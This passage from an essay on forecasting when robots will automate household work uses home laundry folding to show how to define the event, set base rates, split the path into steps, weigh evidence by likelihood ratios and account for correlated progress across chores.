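If 60% of the work went ten times as fast, research as a whole would go about 2.2 times as fast, and a ten-year delay between demonstration and service would shrink to about four and a half years. If 90% of the work sped up that much, research would go about 5.3 times as fast, and the delay would shrink to less than two years.

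The slow remainder is largely waiting for things to go wrong in the real world. Understanding AI gives an example from Agility Robotics, another American company. After some time in the field, a few of its humanoids began to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg flexed with every step, and after thousands of steps, crouching would disconnect a cable and straightening the leg would push it back into place. An AI engineer might have diagnosed this in minutes, but only after the robots had walked those thousands of steps. AI could reduce the waiting by testing more robots at once or simulating wear more accurately, so the slow share isn't fixed.

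Producing the robots would also take time. Even if humanoid output doubled every year, building one for each American worker in the most exposed jobs would take until late 2034. Doubling every six months would bring this forward to early 2031, but that assumes the supply of motors, batteries and factory buildings can grow as fast.

### What each view predicts

If Brooks and Goldberg are right, robots will keep failing at tasks where the important contact is out of sight, however much video companies collect. In that case, most of the money in the early 2030s will go to machines that do one job, as Ambi's do, and no humanoid with useful hands will make a profit before late 2035. Holson's experience fits part of this, since he has found that each step towards working with a different table, light and sock seems to take ten times as much data. At that rate, Generalist's dataset is only a little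 over three steps short of Goldberg's total.

People who expect data to transfer predict that each new task will need less robot data than the one before. There are early signs of this. Galbot, a Chinese company, says its pharmacy robot needs five minutes of training for each new product. Generalist and another start-up, Skild AI, reported in 2026 that their models could learn a new task from one demonstration, and Skild's tasks lasted up to ten minutes. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, gives a harder case, in which a robot has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and then gets a backpack with buckles. If transfer works as well as its supporters hope, robots should soon manage the buckles with little or no extra training.

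Unlike either side's prediction, the industrial explosion argument depends on what happens to AI research. According to this argument, progress in robotics will speed up after AI systems take over most of the research, even if robot data is still growing at the old rate, and motors and hands will improve along with the policies. Most physical work would then be automated years, rather than decades, after most office work. Someone who believes this can agree with Brooks about every robot on sale today and still expect his later dates to be wrong.

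## How should task-by-task evidence change a forecast?

Most published forecasts about automating physical work give a date or a percentage but no way to work out how much a new robot video should change it. To use task-level evidence, a forecaster needs a well-defined event, a starting probability and a rule for updating it. Laundry is a good example because there is more evidence about it than about most chores. The event could be that, by the end of 2029, a robot on sale folds a household's mixed laundry in at least 10,000 homes with less than one intervention a week.

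Every probability and likelihood ratio in this worked example is illustrative. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### Writing an event that somebody can judge

Two people could agree on all the facts in 2030 and still disagree about whether this event had happened. To prevent that, the forecaster has to define the terms in advance, for example like this:

- On sale: any household in at least one country can buy or rent the robot at a published price. Successive models from one company count together.
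- Mixed laundry: T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets and sweaters, as in the task description by Rivière and Denain, which leaves out shirts that need unbuttoning first. The robot must fold at least 90% of these items well enough to satisfy an average person.
- 10,000 homes: the robot folds at least one load a week in each home for 13 weeks in a row. Preorders and laundromats don't count.
- Under one intervention a week: each of the 10,000 homes has fewer than 13 interventions over the 13 weeks. It counts whether the owner frees a stuck sleeve or a remote worker takes over.

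The limit applies to each home because an average could hide frequent interventions in some of them. If 8,000 homes had one intervention every two weeks and 2,000 had five, the average would be 0.9 a week, even though robots kept getting stuck in a fifth of the homes.

The forecaster also has to decide who will judge the result and from what data. Companies often leave out how often a person has to step in, which is the number that matters most here. When the start-up Flourish Robots opened preorders for a $3,555 home robot in September 2026, it listed loading the dishwasher among the chores. Digital Trends' *Flourish 1 promises to learn household chores in 30 minutes* pointed out that the announcement did not establish how often a person would have to help. If the answer is automatically "no" when companies publish nothing, the forecaster is partly predicting whether they will publish. It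 would be better to accept an independent survey of owners as well, and to name the judges before the results come in.

### Where home laundry stands today

Weave launched Isaac 0, a stationary folding robot, in February 2026 and has shipped it to homes and businesses in California, according to New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties*. New Atlas reports that the robot takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load and combines autonomy with teleoperation. On Epoch's five stages, folding clothes at home with remote help is therefore in pilot deployment, while folding them with less than one intervention a week is "validated in lab" at best. The forecast event requires production deployment, so robots would have to work with much less help and reach many more homes.

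The best public evidence on how often robots need human help comes from Weave's laundromat robots, whose interventions per load halved after Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to pretraining. The scale on the company's chart goes up to 20 interventions per full load. If the robots needed about 16 before and eight after, a family with four such loads a week would still need 32 interventions a week, and reducing that to one would take five more halvings.

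Isaac 0 is probably in very few homes. Weave claims that the robot folds more than 1,000 pounds of laundry a week, which led New Atlas' reporter to suspect that few of the robots were in use. If a home does four 8-pound loads a week, 1,000 pounds is the laundry of about 31 homes. To reach 10,000 homes by October 2029, when the last possible 13-week period starts, Weave would have to double the number of homes about every five months.

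Other companies are also starting small. Flourish's first batch is 50 robots. New Atlas' *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* reports that Nori Robotics is building 100 robots in its second batch, for owners who want to train the machines themselves. Still, a company with a large factory could make 10,000 robots in much less than a year, so the number of homes with robots could rise suddenly once a robot is good enough.

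### Choosing a starting probability

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended starting a forecast with how similar cases turned out, before considering what is special about the case at hand. Forecasters call this the outside view, and they call the similar cases the reference class.

Choosing the reference class is difficult because every robot belongs to many. The record looks good for home robots as a whole, since robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are already common, but much worse for home laundry-folding machines. Nakamura (2026) recounts in *家庭用ロボットは、なぜ洗濯物たたみから始まるのか* that Japan's Laundroid attracted high expectations but never went on sale because its makers could not fix its high cost and poor reliability. A forecaster should choose classes by features likely to affect the delay, such as handling cloth or working around children, and preferably before seeing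 the resulting forecasts.

Robotaxis and warehouse picking both took about six years to go from paid service to wide service. Six years from Isaac 0's launch is 2032, more than two years after the forecast's deadline. But reaching 10,000 homes could take less time, because that is a small market compared with a robotaxi service in 15 cities. A forecaster who also takes Laundroid into account might start at 10%.

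The measured rate of improvement can then change this forecast. Five halvings between February 2026 and October 2029 would require one about every nine months. At the pace of Xiaomi's nut-loading robot, all five would take about nine months, but at the pace of Tesla's self-driving software they would take more than eight years. Clothes vary much more than nuts, but a failed fold is easier to recover from than a driving error. The required pace is therefore plausible, though not the obvious one to assume. Suppose this raises the forecast to 20%.

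### Splitting the path into steps

Another way to reach a number is to split the event into steps and estimate the chance of each one, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

1. By the end of 2027, at least 500 homes use the same company's robot to fold laundry every week, with any amount of help: 0.7.
2. If so, by the end of 2028 the robot needs under one intervention a week in most of its homes: 0.6.
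3. If both have happened, 10,000 homes meet the full standard by the end of 2029: 0.5.

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

This agrees with the 20%, but the agreement is not new evidence, because the same facts about Weave and past delays influenced both estimates.

Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. A company whose robot is in 500 homes has more data and more money, which makes the reliability step more likely. If the forecaster used the unconditional probability of that step, say 0.45, the result would fall to 16%.

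Multiplying the chances of each step also leaves out companies that miss a date and catch up. For example, a company could start in 2028 with a much better robot and sell it quickly. If the event still has a 5% chance when nobody reaches 500 homes by the end of 2027, this adds 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 percentage points, to the forecast. Omissions like this matter more as the number of steps grows. Multiplying ten steps with a 0.8 chance each gives only 11%, even if the event could happen in several other ways.

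Comparing estimates for each step also shows why two people disagree, or whether they agree only by accident. Suppose Ana uses the numbers above, while Ben estimates 0.9, 0.9 and 0.25, which also gives 20%. Ana has doubts about every step, while Ben is fairly sure the robot will become reliable but doubts it will reach 10,000 homes. If the first two steps happen, Ana's forecast should rise to 50% but Ben's only to 25%. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends trying your own probabilities in someone else's breakdown, because correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one.

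### Which observations would move the number?

Long-range forecasts are hard to check, so it helps to pair them with questions that resolve sooner. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* cites a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Phil Tetlock to use clusters of questions whose answers give an early indication of which of several futures is likely.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for finding useful forecasting questions. Experts drew simplified networks of questions, which they chose for how much the answers would change a forecast about AI risk. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) later opened the questions to the public. For each early question, forecasters estimate the chance of the final event twice, once assuming the answer is yes and once assuming it is no.

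In Ana's forecast, reaching 500 homes would raise the probability from about 20% to 30%, and failing to reach them would lower it to 5%. Once 500 homes have the robot, the reliability step matters more, because success would raise her forecast from 30% to 50% and failure would lower it to near zero.

There should be news about the first step soon. Weave planned to ship Isaac 1, its mobile home robot, in California from autumn 2026, and PYMNTS gives 2027 for the wider United States. These observations would raise the forecast:

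- Weave or a competitor reaches 500 active homes before the end of 2027.
- A company publishes its interventions per home, and they halve at least every nine months.
- Its robots multiply while its remote staff stays the same size.

Long shipping delays, a serious injury or many returned robots would lower the forecast. A new list of chores on a company's website should hardly change it.

### How much a new result should count

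To decide how much to change a forecast, the forecaster can compare how likely the new result would be if the event were going to happen with how likely it would be if it weren't:

likelihood ratio = P(result | event will happen) / P(result | event won't happen)

The ratio multiplies the odds of the event:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecast gives an event a 20% probability, so the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A company then posts a well-chosen video of its robot folding a basket of clothes. The chance of seeing such a video by now is perhaps 90% if the event is going to happen and perhaps 60% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability to 27%.

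Now suppose independent testers put the robot in 30 homes for three months, and it meets the standard. That result might have a 60% chance if the event were going to happen and a 10% chance if it weren't. The ratio is 6, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, and the probability rises from 20% to 60%.

The table ranks several kinds of evidence in this way, starting from 20% each time. All the numbers are illustrative.

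| Evidence | Chance if the event will happen | Chance if it won't | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place on a simulated benchmark | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Company video of chosen takes | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Uncut company run that counts every attempt | 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| Good company test in unfamiliar homes, with rules fixed in advance | 75% | 25% | 3 | 43% |
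| Most paying households keep the robot for a year | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Independent field test that the robot passes | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Records from hundreds of homes showing under one intervention a week | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |

Evidence ranks low if it would be easy to produce without a dependable robot. Physical Intelligence says that making a robot succeed half the time is not hard, but making it succeed every time is very hard, so a video of selected takes ranks near the bottom. A list of chores a robot can supposedly do ranks even lower, because a company could make such a claim years before any of its robots worked in a home. For example, ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) repeats a company's claim that its robot can load washers, fold towels, chop vegetables and stock shelves.

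Benchmarks have a similar problem. METR expects them to be easier than real tasks in the same field, because benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for. A test on real robots can also become less informative once people compete on it. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies for RoboArena often didn't complete their assigned evaluations. If they dropped the comparisons that were going badly for them, a high rating would tell us less about how good a policy is.

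Failed tests and missing evidence should also change the forecast. If the robot failed the independent test, the ratio would be 40%/90%, or about 0.44, and the forecast would fall from 20% to 10%. If no video appeared by the expected date, the ratio would be 10%/40%, or 0.25, and the forecast would fall from 20% to 6%. Nearly every company close to selling a robot would make a video, so the absence of one is fairly strong evidence, even though the appearance of one is weak evidence.

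Multiplying ratios works only if each result adds new information. Once a forecaster has seen one video of a robot folding shirts, nine more from the same laboratory are likely whether or not the robot will ever be dependable. If each video has a ratio of 1.5 on its own, the ten together might have a ratio of 1.7, whereas multiplying would give 58 and raise a forecast of 20% to 94%. Similarly, if a robot has already passed the field test, a video of it folding adds almost nothing.

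### If one model improves many tasks at once

The most serious objection to this procedure is that it treats laundry as a separate problem with its own history. Earlier developers programmed or trained robots for each task separately, so progress on one did little for the others. If a single general model now improves folding, dishwashing and tidying together, forecasts based on past delays could be far too long.

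*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It describes a Physical Intelligence model that learns from failed and clumsy attempts as well as good ones. Ordinary training on such a mixture would produce a policy that averages good and bad methods. To avoid this, the developers label each attempt with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, they ask the model for a fast, top-quality attempt without mistakes.

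Ai and colleagues report that the model matched more specialised models at operating an espresso machine, with no further training for the task. It also folded a T-shirt on a robot that had never trained on laundry, about as well as expert teleoperators did on their first tries with that robot. A person could talk it through a new task, such as putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. If these results hold up outside the company, data from a failure in one kitchen could help robots with different jobs elsewhere.

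General language models might be another shared cause of progress across many tasks. Anthropic finds that newer models are better at recognising when a robot policy's next action will fail, which could help with almost any chore.

The forecaster can assign this possibility a probability instead of assuming either that the old delays will continue or that they no longer apply. Suppose there is a 25% chance that general models make household robots dependable in the next few years. Suppose also that laundry has a 60% chance of reaching the target if they do and about a 7% chance if they don't. The overall probability is still 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.2. If independent tests confirmed the results for π0.7 and the forecaster raised the 25% to 50%, the laundry forecast would rise to 33%.

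### Why correlation widens the forecast

A common cause matters even more for a forecast about housework as a whole. Suppose there are 20 chores, each with a 20% chance of reaching a similar target by the end of 2029. On average, four will reach it. If the chores are independent, the total will probably be close to four. If they share the 25% chance of a break, the average is still four, but totals far from four are much more likely.

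| Chores that reach the target (illustrative) | If independent | With a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of none | 1% | 19% |
| Chance of ten or more | 0.3% | 22% |

The general formula is

variance = n·p·(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of chores, p is the chance for each, and ρ is the correlation between any two. The last factor is the design effect that applies to repeated trials in one home. Here ρ is one third, so the standard deviation rises from 1.8 chores to 4.8. Rating more chores would not remove this uncertainty, since all the ratings depend on whether the break happens.

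Success at one chore would also raise the forecast for the others. If robots reached the target for laundry, the chance that a break had occurred would rise from 25% to 75%, and the forecast for each other chore would rise from 20% to 47%. In reality, the correlation will vary between pairs of chores. It should be stronger between laundry and bed-making, which both involve cloth, than between laundry and cooking.

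Even a common cause may not automate a whole job, because one remaining task can keep a person on site, as in the hotel. METR likewise points out that when and how quickly an economy automates will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated.

### When robots are ready but people don't buy them

Another objection is that reaching 10,000 homes depends on more than the robot's skill. Popular Science notes that a folding robot would be far less appealing if it brought even a small risk of hitting or crushing a child, and that laundromats will wash and fold clothes for much less than $7,000. Some buyers will refuse to let a remote worker look through cameras in their home. A robot could therefore meet the reliability standard in 2028 and still sell only 2,000 units by the end of 2029.

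Capability is best forecast separately from deployment. A suitable capability forecast would be the probability that, by the end of 2029, any robot passes an independent 13-week test in 100 homes with under one intervention a week in each. If that forecast is 45% and the forecast for deployment in 10,000 homes is 20%, the gap roughly indicates how much cost, law, custom and production matter. Someone who wants to know about laundry workers' jobs would need the deployment forecast, while an engineer would learn more from the capability forecast.

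Deployment can also make robots look more capable than they are. A company with enough remote staff could put robots that need constant help into 10,000 homes. The event's limit on interventions excludes these robots.

### Recognising a real break in the trend

Someone who relies on past delays can also keep explaining away good news until the forecast is obviously wrong. Progress sometimes speeds up, and the record of older robots can't show when that will happen. But companies often announce breakthroughs, even in years when little changes, so an announcement is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

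A repeated measurement is much better evidence. Suppose robots need 32 interventions a week today. If the number halves every 20 months, as with Tesla's slow trend, it will be about 23 in ten months. If it halves every five months, it will be eight. With reports from a few hundred homes, chance could not easily explain that difference. The forecaster can decide in advance to count a figure below about 14 as evidence for the fast trend, and to give past delays less weight if that happens.

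This works only if the garments, homes and counting rules stay the same. A company could halve its interventions by accepting fewer sweaters.

### What a repeated rating should publish

A yearly update of Epoch's ratings could supply these measurements. Memmesheimer and colleagues offer a partial model. Their panel tested each robot twice, with pass marks agreed in advance, and also covered interaction with people and economic viability. The panel found that industrial safety standards mostly assume healthy working adults who know a machine's risks, so a rating of home robots would need separate tests of safety around children and visitors.

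For each task, a repeated rating should publish:

- the task description, the pass mark and any change since the previous rating, with older evidence rated again under the new rules
- the robot, its software version and the date
- the number of homes or sites, how the testers chose them, and how many dropped out
- every attempt and its result, grouped by home or site
- every intervention, including who helped and for how long
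- the cycle time and the mix of objects, such as the shares of towels, T-shirts and jeans
- the full yearly cost, including remote staff and repairs
- injuries, near misses and damage
- who collected the evidence and who paid for it
- the raters' probability that the task will reach the next stage within one year and within three

Readers could later use the probabilities to check the raters' judgement. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Fourteen tasks would give fourteen one-year forecasts to score every year. But if the results had a correlation of one third, those fourteen would be worth fewer than three independent forecasts, so it would take many years to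 find out how good the raters were.
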